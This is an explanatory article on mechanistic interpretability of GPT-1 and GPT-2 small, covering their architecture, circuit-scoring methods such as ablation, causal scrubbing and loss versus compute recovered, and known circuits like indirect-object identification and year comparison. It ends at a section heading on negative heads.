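# Fully understanding a small early language model: GPT-1, GPT-2 small and what it would take

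## The models and the question

GPT-1 and GPT-2 small are language models, which are neural networks that take in text and give a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. Both are transformers, the design behind nearly all later language models. Each has about 120 million parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. That is tiny by 2026 standards. The weights are public, so anyone with a laptop can run either model and record every number it computes on the way to a prediction.

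Even so, nobody can fully explain how either model works. OpenAI's researchers designed a training process, and that process, rather than any person, set the weights. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey, developers almost always build such systems without understanding the mechanisms inside them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those mechanisms. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code.

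### What the models learned from, and what they can do

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained GPT-1 on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them adventure, fantasy or romance. They wanted a model that could learn other tasks quickly. After this general training, they fine-tuned it by training it further on labelled examples of one task at a time. The fine-tuned model beat the previous best system on 9 of 12 tests. Given a short story and two possible endings, it chose the right ending 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier system.

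GPT-2 was trained on broader text than GPT-1 and tested without fine-tuning for each task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted, removed Wikipedia pages, and kept about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They trained models of four sizes on this text, the smallest of which is GPT-2 small. Given ten candidates for a common noun missing from a children's book passage, GPT-2 small chose correctly 87.65% of the time, slightly better than the previous record. It did worse on passages whose last word humans can guess only with at least 50 tokens of context, predicting 46% of those words correctly against a record of 59%.

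People now use GPT-2 small for interpretability research rather than for its abilities. It suits that research because it is about the smallest well-known model that handles ordinary English, and because so much earlier work on it is available. For example, Wu, Gao and colleagues released a full set of tools for reading its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) along with *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, their work on a far larger model.

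### One token's path through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small first cuts its input into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. Each token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. As an example, we can follow the token "York" in a text that ends in "New York".

The model looks up "York" in a table, the embedding, and finds a list of 768 numbers. It then adds another list of 768 numbers that represents the token's position in the text, which can be up to 1,024 tokens long. The sum is the start of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

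Twelve layers follow, each with an attention step and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) step. Only the attention step moves information between positions. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which work in parallel. At "York", a head multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a query, a vector of 64 numbers. At "York" and every earlier position, it uses two more matrices to get a key and a value, also of 64 numbers each. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64), is that position's score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. The head then averages the values using these weights, expands the result to 768 numbers with a fourth matrix, and adds it to the stream at "York". Researchers say that a head "attends to" the positions that get large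 weights. A head that attends from "York" to "New" can therefore add to the stream at "York" the information that the previous word was "New", which distinguishes the American city from the English one.

The MLP step works on each position separately and has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the stream and passes it through a function called GELU, which maps strongly negative values to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed output vector by the result and adds it to the stream. For example, a neuron might be active at "York" only when "New" came before, and its output vector might make "City" and "Times" more likely to follow.

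After the twelfth layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This gives 50,257 scores, called logits, which a final softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. Since each part only adds to the stream, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the logits as a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. The sum is less helpful than it looks because what each part adds depends on what all the earlier parts have written. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard mean and spread, complicates the sum further, since GPT-2 applies it before each step and once more at the end.

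The full inventory is short:

| Part of GPT-2 small | Number | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 50,257 vectors of 768 | 38.6 million |
| Position embedding | 1,024 vectors of 768 | 0.8 million |
| Attention heads | 12 layers × 12 = 144 | 28.3 million |
| MLP neurons | 12 layers × 3,072 = 36,864 | 56.7 million |

That makes about 85 million weights in the layers and 39 million in the embeddings. OpenAI first gave the total as 117 million and later corrected it to 124 million, so both figures still circulate.

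GPT-1 has the same 12 layers, 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Its vocabulary is smaller, at roughly 40,000 tokens, so its embeddings hold about 31 million weights and the whole model between 116 and 117 million. It can process at most 512 tokens at a time. GPT-1 also normalises the stream itself after each addition, whereas GPT-2 normalises only the copy used as input to each step. This difference is less visible but matters more for taking the model apart, because the stream in GPT-1 is not a simple running total and the sum of contributions needs correcting at every layer.

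### Terms for predictions and for parts

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A model that gave the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits on that token. Perplexity expresses the same loss as a number of equally likely choices. GPT-1's perplexity of 18.4 on its books means its predictions were, on average, about as good as a random guess among 18 tokens.

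Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of predictions with each other instead of with the text. If the model gives probabilities p and an explanation of the model gives q, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens, which is zero only when p and q are identical. For a model that gives two tokens 50% each and an explanation that gives them 75% and 25%, it is about 0.21 bits. An explanation can have the same cross-entropy loss as the model while getting different tokens wrong, and the KL divergence will then be above zero.

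A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, often as a direction in its activations. Nanda admits that the idea is fuzzy, and gives as examples "this text is Python code" and "this token is the last one in the phrase Eiffel Tower". Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things rather than to one feature. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

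The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which makes the features interfere with one another. Three features can share a plane, for instance, if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. A reading of any one of them then picks up minus one half of each of the others, which does little harm as long as two of them seldom occur together. Superposition would be useful in GPT-2 small, where 18,432 neurons have written into a stream with only 768 dimensions by the middle of the network.

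A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that is said to carry out a behaviour. One example is the group of heads that leads GPT-2 small to finish sentences like "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul passed the salt to" with "Anna" rather than "Paul". The standard way to test such a claim is ablation, in which a researcher replaces a part's output or weight with zero, an average or a value from another input, and sees what changes. If zeroing a supposed "New York" neuron leaves the prediction of "City" unchanged, either the neuron does something else or another part does the same job.

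### What the 2021 framework could read from the weights

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made the first serious attempt to reverse engineer transformer language models from the bottom up. They started with the simplest models they could build, transformers with no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention, and ignored layer normalisation.

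With no layers at all, a transformer is just the embedding E followed by the output matrix U. Their product is a table with a row and a column for every token, and the best that such a table can do is to record which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). Add one attention layer, and the logits at position i become

logits(i) = U·E·t(i) + Σₕ Σⱼ aₕ(i, j) · U·OVₕ·E·t(j)

Here t(j) is the token at position j, aₕ(i, j) is the weight with which head h attends from i to j, and OVₕ is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The first term is the old table of pairs. Each head adds two more tables. The query-key circuit gives the attention score for every pair of a current token and an earlier one. The output-value circuit gives the effect of an attended token on the score of every possible next token. Together they link three tokens, an earlier one and, after a gap, the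 current token and the predicted next one. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram. One example is "keep … in mind". Another makes "nes" more likely after "K" if "Israel" appeared earlier, as in Knesset, the name of Israel's parliament. Most of the capacity goes to copying earlier tokens to places where they might plausibly recur. By Elhage and colleagues' measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly did this.

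The tables also explained mistakes. A head stores which tokens attend to *keep* separately from what *keep* makes likelier, so it cannot tie a particular current token to a particular continuation. If it raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This error would have been hard to explain from the model's output alone, but the weights explain it completely.

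"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives a qualified yes to the question of whether its one-layer model is fully understood. It compares this understanding to that of a giant linear regression or a large database, and says "There's no longer any algorithmic mystery." But each expanded table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in their head.

Even the qualified yes is slightly too strong. Attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends strongly to one token attends less to all the others. A skip-trigram that looks powerful in the table can therefore have no effect because a third token in the text draws the attention away. Whether this happens depends on which tokens occur together in real text, and the weights do not contain that information. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on other tokens in a footnote. One can even build two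 heads that compute whether two earlier tokens match, which no sum of skip-trigrams can do because neither token alone gives any information about the answer. The tables are still the right objects to study, but reading them one entry at a time is not enough to predict what the model will do.

With a second layer, heads can use the output of heads in the first. The main result was the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It depends on a head in the layer below that marks each position with the token before it. Even with only two layers, the analysis contained an error, because a software bug discovered later had hidden some of the connections between heads.

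The next step was to put the MLP layers back and study larger models, but the programme stalled there. The method works by multiplying matrices together, and GELU prevents this because it is nonlinear. In a one-layer model, one can still calculate what feeds into a neuron and how the neuron affects the logits. Connecting the two requires knowing what the neuron responds to, however, and in a deep model the neurons also feed other neurons. Elhage and colleagues had little success finding neurons with a clear meaning, except some in the early layers that responded to groups of short phrases with similar senses. MLP layers hold two thirds of the weights in the layers of a standard transformer. The share that anyone could explain without them is smaller than the remaining third, since many attention heads use the neurons' output. In notes added in 2023, Chris Olah, who led the project, called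 the limited progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness and cited evidence that the typical neuron in a language model is polysemantic.

### The question

Can anyone understand GPT-1 or GPT-2 small completely? A full understanding would explain all of the model's behaviour, but researchers disagree about how exact the explanation must be, whether a person must be able to grasp it, and how to find it. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), hopes for an interpretable GPT-1, and would train a new model with far fewer connections and test it against increasingly strict metrics. Other researchers would keep the trained weights and decompose them into simple parts that each do one job. Those who prefer to work from activations disagree about whether to train a second network to find the features or study the model's own neurons. Some researchers equate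 understanding with prediction, and accept an explanation only if it lets them deduce the model's performance from its weights without measuring it on samples. Others would give up the goal of completeness because they think a model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person could take in.

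## How an explanation of a model is scored

To tell a good explanation of a model from a bad one, researchers usually build something that works only in the way the explanation describes, run it in place of the model, and measure how much worse the predictions get. Scoring methods differ in what they substitute for the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out, and in what they compare the drop in prediction quality with.

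### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

To test a circuit, a researcher ablates everything outside it and runs what remains. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this for the heads that let GPT-2 small finish "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul passed the salt to" with "Anna". It measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit difference of 4 makes "Anna" about 55 times as likely as "Paul".

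Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model M over many such sentences, and F(C) that of the circuit C on its own. Write M \ K for the model without the parts in a set K. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of parts of C.
- Minimality: for every part v of C, there is some set K of other parts such that |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))| is large.

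Suppose a model has two heads that can copy "Anna" to the output, and the second does so only when the first fails. The model's logit difference is 4. A researcher who finds only the first head has a circuit that also scores 4, so it is perfectly faithful. If the researcher then removes that head from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's score drops to 0, but the model's stays at 4 because the second head copies "Anna" instead. The circuit's incompleteness is the difference between these two scores, which is 4.

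Adding the second head fixes this. If the researcher also adds a third head that does nothing on these sentences, the circuit fails minimality, because removing that head never changes the score. The definition includes the set K so that the two useful heads still pass. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other has the same effect, but once the second head is gone, removing the first lowers the score from 4 to 0.

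GPT-2 small has such backup heads. Wang and colleagues' proposed circuit had a logit difference within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, which they reported as 87% of its performance. They also built a cruder circuit that left out the backups. It came within 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness even though it was the worse explanation. Completeness is much harder to check, because the number of possible sets K doubles with every part added to the circuit. Tests on random sets and whole groups of heads revealed no serious problem in the full circuit, but a search for the most damaging set found one with a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference.

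*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that a percentage score also depends on whether one averages before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 3 and 3. Averaging first gives 3 out of 3, or 100%. Computing the percentage for each sentence first gives 300% and 60%, which average to 180%. Neither score shows that the circuit's logit difference is wrong on both sentences.

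An explanation can also be scored by its size at a fixed level of performance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) search for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 on a task with two possible answers, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right one, and count its connections. As a check, they also remove only the circuit from the model. The circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the task if performance survives when everything else is removed and collapses when the circuit is removed.

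### What to put in place of a missing part

All of this depends on what "removing" a part means. A part has to output something, or the parts after it cannot run. If a(x) is its normal output on an input x, the main choices are these:

| Ablation | Replacement for a(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The average of a(x′) over many inputs x′ |
| Resample | a(x′) for one input x′ drawn at random |
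| Counterfactual | a(x*), where x* is x with the relevant detail changed |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on the task |

Replacing a neuron's output with zero is the simplest choice but often a poor one. If the output always lies between 9 and 11, later parts of the model may rely on receiving about 10. Setting it to zero can then do great harm, even if the variation between 9 and 11 carries no useful information. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the output with its mean, about 10. But if a neuron's output is always either 0 or 20, its mean is a value that the rest of the model has never received.

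Resampling would supply 0 or 20. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that resampling best matches what people mean when they call a part of a model unimportant. They usually mean that the part doesn't need to carry information specific to the current input, rather than that its output could be anything at all.

Resampling a value causes a problem because the new value carries information about some other input. A head that would have copied "Anna" may now copy "Mary", so the model loses the right name and also gets a wrong one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Its method replaces the value with the constant that does the least damage on average. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because the expected damage from a random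 replacement is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

Optimal ablation, which replaces a part's output with the best constant, was tested on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using sentences with two names. For the median part, it did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of a typical part's apparent importance under those methods therefore came from the replacement rather than from the loss of information. When optimal ablation replaces many parts at once, however, the constants are fitted to the task and may push the model towards good answers in a way that the original parts never did.

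No choice of ablation is neutral, because the ablation helps to define the task. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves that information, so the circuit can leave the connection out, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. The right circuit depends on whether working out the position is part of the behaviour one wants to explain.

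The choice of texts to average over raises the same issue. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates, but with three unrelated names. At the last word of such a sentence, an ablated head still outputs what these sentences have in common, such as that a name should come next, and loses only the information about which name is repeated. The circuit therefore has to choose between "Anna" and "Paul", but the ablated heads still supply the sentence structure.

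Gao and colleagues instead average over all the text they trained their model on. This average contains almost nothing specific to the task, so the circuit itself has to compute anything it needs to know about the context. This makes the test harder to pass, and an explanation that passes it covers more of what the model does. But a failure is harder to interpret, because values typical of general text may be unusual for this kind of sentence. A low score can mean that the circuit lacks a part or that the replacements have disrupted the parts it has. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that even this kind of mean ablation is a weaker test than causal scrubbing.

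### Causal scrubbing, step by step

The ablations above test which parts of the model matter, while causal scrubbing also tests claims about what each part computes. A researcher draws a diagram of the proposed algorithm, matches each step to a part of the model, and swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the diagram implies the swap should make no difference.

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues illustrate their test with a small model that takes three numbers and has to answer yes if the first or the second is greater than 3. Parts A, B and C each read all three numbers, and part D turns their outputs into an answer. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks the second, and D answers yes if either check succeeds. It treats C and the third number as irrelevant.

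1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7). The right answer is yes. Keep this answer for the end.
2. If the hypothesis is right, any other input for which the answer is yes should serve D equally well. Draw one at random, say (8, 0, 4). Here the first check succeeds and the second fails.
3. Find a new input for A on which the first check succeeds, such as (5, 1, 2), and a new input for B on which the second check fails, such as (9, 2, 6).
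4. A should need only the first number, so keep the 5 and take the other two numbers from a random input. Run A on the result. Do the same for B, keeping only the 2.
5. C should not matter at all, so run it on another random input.
6. Give the outputs of A, B and C to D, and measure the loss of its answer against the "yes" from the first step.

By the end, D is working with pieces of several unrelated inputs, but it should still output yes if the hypothesis is right. If A uses the third number, contrary to the hypothesis, the loss will rise because the fourth step scrambled that number. If D outputs yes only when both checks succeed, one success and one failure will make it output no. The researcher repeats the procedure many times and compares the average loss with the model's normal loss.

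Redwood Research converts the result into a percentage:

recovered = (L(shuffled) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(shuffled) − L(model))

Here L(shuffled) is the loss when the model's answers are randomly paired with the wrong inputs. A score of 100% means the swaps did not raise the loss on average, and 0% means the answers became no better than shuffled ones.

The method showed how incomplete some popular explanations were. Redwood Research tested a simple account of induction heads, which copy whatever followed the current token earlier in the text, on a two-layer model with no MLP layers. The account recovered only 35% of the performance. They raised this to 86% with a revised account that let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, gave them more information from the first layer, and treated three first-layer heads as a special case. In another small model, which checks whether brackets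 balance, a hypothesis with three claims recovered 72%. The pairs of these claims that they tested recovered more, 84% or 88%, because a less specific hypothesis permits fewer swaps and so has fewer ways to fail.

Causal scrubbing can miss some errors. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a part of the model detects. It can also score an incomplete hypothesis too highly. GPT-2 small has heads that make the correct name less likely in sentences like the one about Anna and Paul, and a hypothesis that ignores these heads allows the test to scramble them, which may improve the predictions. The test can also require too much computation, because it follows every path through the model separately and the number of paths can grow exponentially with depth. Even a clear percentage is hard to interpret, and one of the method's creators wrote a few months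 later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

### Scoring a description of a neuron

Explanations of single neurons or features are usually short descriptions in words, such as "words related to cooking". In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to score them automatically. GPT-4, acting as the explainer, looked at passages where a neuron was active and wrote a description. A language model acting as the simulator then read only the description and a passage, and guessed how active the neuron would be at each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses s and the real activations a:

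score = cov(s, a) / (sd(s) × sd(a))

It is 1 if the guesses rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if they are no use.

OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model, which has more than eight times as many as GPT-2 small. Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Having GPT-4 generate counterexamples and revise its first attempt improved the descriptions, but human-written ones were still better.

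A description that is too broad can still score well on correlation. For example, a neuron might be active on "stop" only after "don't". In a ten-token passage where "stop" appears once after "don't" and once elsewhere, the description "the word stop" predicts activity at both places. One of these predictions is wrong, but the correlation between predicted and actual activity is still 0.67.

A good correlation also leaves open whether the description captures what matters to the rest of the model. A stronger test puts the simulator's guesses into the model in place of the neuron's real activations and runs it. Bills and colleagues called this ablation scoring. Let D measure how far the model's predictions move from the original ones:

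score = 1 − D(neuron set to simulated values) / D(neuron set to its mean)

The score is 1 if replacing a neuron's activity with the simulated values leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if the simulated values work no better than a constant. The effect of an error on the score depends on how much it changes the prediction of the next token, rather than on the size of the error itself.

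*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons by intervening on the neurons. It found little or no causal effect of the kind the descriptions implied, even for the descriptions with the highest confidence. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the causal approach to a single weight. It ablates the weight across the whole training distribution and calculates how much of the effect can be explained by a description of when the weight matters.

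Testing a complete explanation of GPT-2 small's neurons would require replacing the activations of all 36,864 with simulated values at once. This test is far harder to pass than separate tests of each neuron, because errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones. It also requires a score for the whole model.

### Loss recovered and compute recovered

Two such scores are in use. Loss recovered is the share of the gap between a baseline's loss and the model's loss that the explanation closes:

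loss recovered = (L(baseline) − L(explanation)) / (L(baseline) − L(model))

Compute recovered is the share of total training compute that the model had used when its loss equaled the explanation's. An explanation that recovers 50% predicts text as well as the model did halfway through training.

A case from Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, shows how far apart the two can be. They trained a language model with 67 million parameters and split the weight matrices in its layers into thousands of simple pieces. A second network then judged which pieces mattered at each token. When they kept only the pieces that it scored above a low threshold, the loss on new text was 2.95, compared with 2.71 for the original model. (These losses use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.)

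For a baseline, take a guess that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so the loss is ln(50,277), or about 10.83. Then

loss recovered = (10.83 − 2.95) / (10.83 − 2.71) = 7.88 / 8.12 ≈ 97%

The compute recovered was 11.3%. Both figures are correct, and they describe the same explanation.

Loss recovered and compute recovered differ because a model's loss falls very unevenly during training. The model first learns which tokens are common and which often follow which, and the loss drops by several units in a short time. It then has to learn rarer words, facts and patterns, each of which helps with only a few tokens. In this case the first 11.3% of the compute took the loss from about 10.83 to 2.95, and the other 88.7% took it to 2.71. Loss recovered measures how much of the total drop in loss the explanation achieves, while compute recovered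 measures the share of the training compute needed to reach the explanation's loss.

Braun and colleagues measured the loss with several rules for choosing which pieces to keep. Adding the loss recovered from the same uniform baseline gives this comparison:

| Pieces kept | Loss | Loss recovered | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Random strength for those judged less important | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
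| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 97.0% | 11.3% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

By loss recovered, these look almost equally good. By compute recovered, the best scores ten times as high as the worst. An increase of just 0.01 in the loss is enough to cost 17.6% of the compute. The best row is also the least informative as an explanation, because keeping all the pieces amounts to running nearly the original weights and shows nothing about which of them matter for which text. (Braun and colleagues also test the decomposition with adversarial ablations, which look for the most harmful way to remove the pieces that it marks as unimportant.)

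Loss recovered also depends on the baseline. A model with badly damaged activations can do worse than a uniform guess, because it may assign high probability to wrong tokens. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of notes and replies, gives an example where the baseline's loss is 13, the model's is 2 and the explanation's is 3. About 91% of the loss is recovered, although an increase from 2 to 3 would undo a great deal of training. A baseline with a lower loss gives a lower percentage. In the case from Braun and colleagues, a baseline loss of 5 instead of 10.83 would reduce the 97% to about 90% for the same explanation.

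Compute recovered does not require choosing such a baseline, and it is more revealing for anyone who wants to explain what makes a model better than a crude one. But it does not measure the share of the model's mechanisms that someone has explained. A small error on every token and a total failure on a few can produce the same score. Calculating it also requires a record of the loss during training, which OpenAI did not publish for GPT-1 or GPT-2 small, so researchers would have to estimate it from comparable models. The estimate depends on how those models were trained. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss further, so a run planned to be short could reach a loss of 2.95 with even less compute than a long run had used when it reached the same loss.

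### What the scores leave out

Few of these scores depend on the size of the explanation. The whole model, used as its own explanation, is perfectly faithful and complete, and recovers all of the loss and compute. Minimality rules out idle parts, but a circuit with ten thousand parts can pass if each of them does something. Gao and colleagues do count connections, but only in circuits that perform one narrow task. Surprise accounting, a proposal to count in bits both the explanation and what it fails to predict, would penalize larger explanations.

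The scores also don't show that a person can understand the explanation. A giant table listing the correct answer for every input can pass causal scrubbing, because the test checks only whether the swaps the explanation permits make the model perform worse. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for understanding, and they spent about a day on each of three circuits checking by hand that they could follow the algorithm. The simulator comes closer to testing understanding, because it has to use a description in words. But it is a language model, and it is given one description at a time. A person could understand all 36,864 neuron descriptions and still not know how the neurons work together.

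Finally, every score depends on the texts used to measure it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports on a GPT-2 circuit that an algorithm found using sentences with two people. Its faithfulness was poor on those sentences, at 0.07, and fell to −0.62 on sentences with three people. Testing on a broad sample of ordinary text helps, but the average can hide rare behaviour almost completely. If an explanation of the 67-million-parameter model were perfect except on one token in a million, where it did no better than a uniform guess, the average loss would rise by about 0.000008.

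## What has been explained in GPT-2 small so far

Most published explanations of GPT-2 small cover one behaviour on one kind of sentence. A few cover a single head or layer on ordinary text.

### The indirect-object circuit

The most detailed of these explanations is still Wang and colleagues' 2022 account of how the model completes sentences like "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul passed the salt to". They call the task indirect object identification because the missing word is the indirect object of the second clause. They built test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's probability averaged 49%.

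The model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads do this. They found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching, which runs the model on one sentence but replaces a head's output, along one chosen route, with that head's output for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference between "Anna" and "Paul" then shrinks, the route contributes to the model's answer.

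Researchers name heads by layer and by number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. In the example sentence, the information travels like this:

1. At the second "Paul", three duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend to the first "Paul" and write its position into the stream.
2. Two previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) mark "sat" as the word after "Paul". Four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) use this mark to attend from the second "Paul" to "sat", which gives another signal that the name is a repeat.
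3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S stands for subject) attend to the second "Paul", pick up these signals and change the queries of the next group, so that it avoids "Paul".
4. Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to "Anna" and copy it to the output.

Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) do the opposite of step 4, making the name they attend to less likely. The last eight heads are backup name movers, most of which copy "Anna" only weakly until the regular name movers fail. Wang and colleagues' abstract on the NeurIPS conference site gives a total of 28 heads, but the paper lists 26, so 26 is the better figure.

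The signal in step 3 turned out to be mostly about position. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences, in which either the repeated name or its earlier position was different. Let p be 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. Let t be 1 if the signal carries the right repeated name, 0 if it carries an unrelated one and −1 if it carries the other name. The logit difference was then roughly

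2.31p + 0.99t

with an average error of 7% of its normal value. Where the name stood before therefore matters more than twice as much as which name it was. Reversing the position signal alone was enough to make the model prefer "Paul".

The circuit also suggests a way to make the model give wrong answers. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, a second mention of the right name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into texts where "Mary" was the answer, and the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of the other name lowered it to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do with these longer texts.

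The circuit scores 87% on faithfulness and also passes the minimality test, though some heads have an effect of only about 1% of the model's logit difference. Its weak point is completeness. In a search for the most damaging removals, the worst sets contained heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what those heads have in common. The full circuit did about as badly on this search as the crude one without backup or negative heads.

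The largest gap in the explanation is the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing all eleven took the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so they must do something essential that the explanation omits. Wang and colleagues also do not know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or how the induction heads produce a position signal. The model's success rate also depends on the set-up. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on its own version of the task.

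### Repeated text, years and days

Outside this circuit, induction heads are better known for continuing repeated text. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-2 small 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most strongly to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and among the twenty that contributed most to predicting the correct next token. Since the tokens were random, the heads could not have relied on meaning.

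A second circuit compares numbers. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) scored this by adding up the probabilities of the valid end years and subtracting those of the invalid ones. The score averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. They traced the behaviour to seven heads and the last four MLP layers. The heads bring the "32" to the end of the sentence, and the MLP layers raise the probabilities of numbers above it. To test the circuit, they ran it on the original sentences and ran the rest of the model on versions whose start year ended in "01". The score stayed at 72.7%, or about 89% of normal. When they swapped the inputs, it fell to −36.6%.

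No single neuron can make this comparison, because a neuron always writes the same output vector and the start year changes only that vector's strength. But the summed outputs of the ten most important neurons in layer 10 approximate it. We don't yet know how the MLP layers arrive at the right combination. The model's representations of the years lie in order along a curve, which seemed to explain it, but performance barely changed when Hanna and colleagues removed the dimensions containing that curve.

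The circuit that compares years also recovers 88.9% of performance on price ranges. The model sometimes uses it where it gives the wrong answer. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the next number should be below 32, but the model uses the circuit and predicts a number above 32. The circuit would help after "1732 is smaller than 17", but there the model relies on other parts of the network and repeats "32". Knowing how the circuit compares years is therefore not enough to predict when the model will use it.

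Gould, Ho and colleagues, in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, studied an even narrower task, the seven prompts of the form "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Head 9.1 raises the next day above the other six, and head 10.3 copies the day in the prompt, which helps to suppress irrelevant words. They reduced the model to these two heads and two MLP layers, and forced both heads to attend only to the day. The reduced model got all seven days right, and also 11 of 12 months, although nobody had chosen its parts with months in mind. A similar set-up gave the correct next number for 83 of the numbers from 1 to 100, a task on which the full model does badly.

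These results show what head 9.1 can do more clearly than what it normally does. In the full model, it puts only about a fifth of its attention on the day. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) later found heads that increment days, months and numbers in models of different designs and sizes, and found that these heads also perform other tasks.

### Negative heads and self-repair

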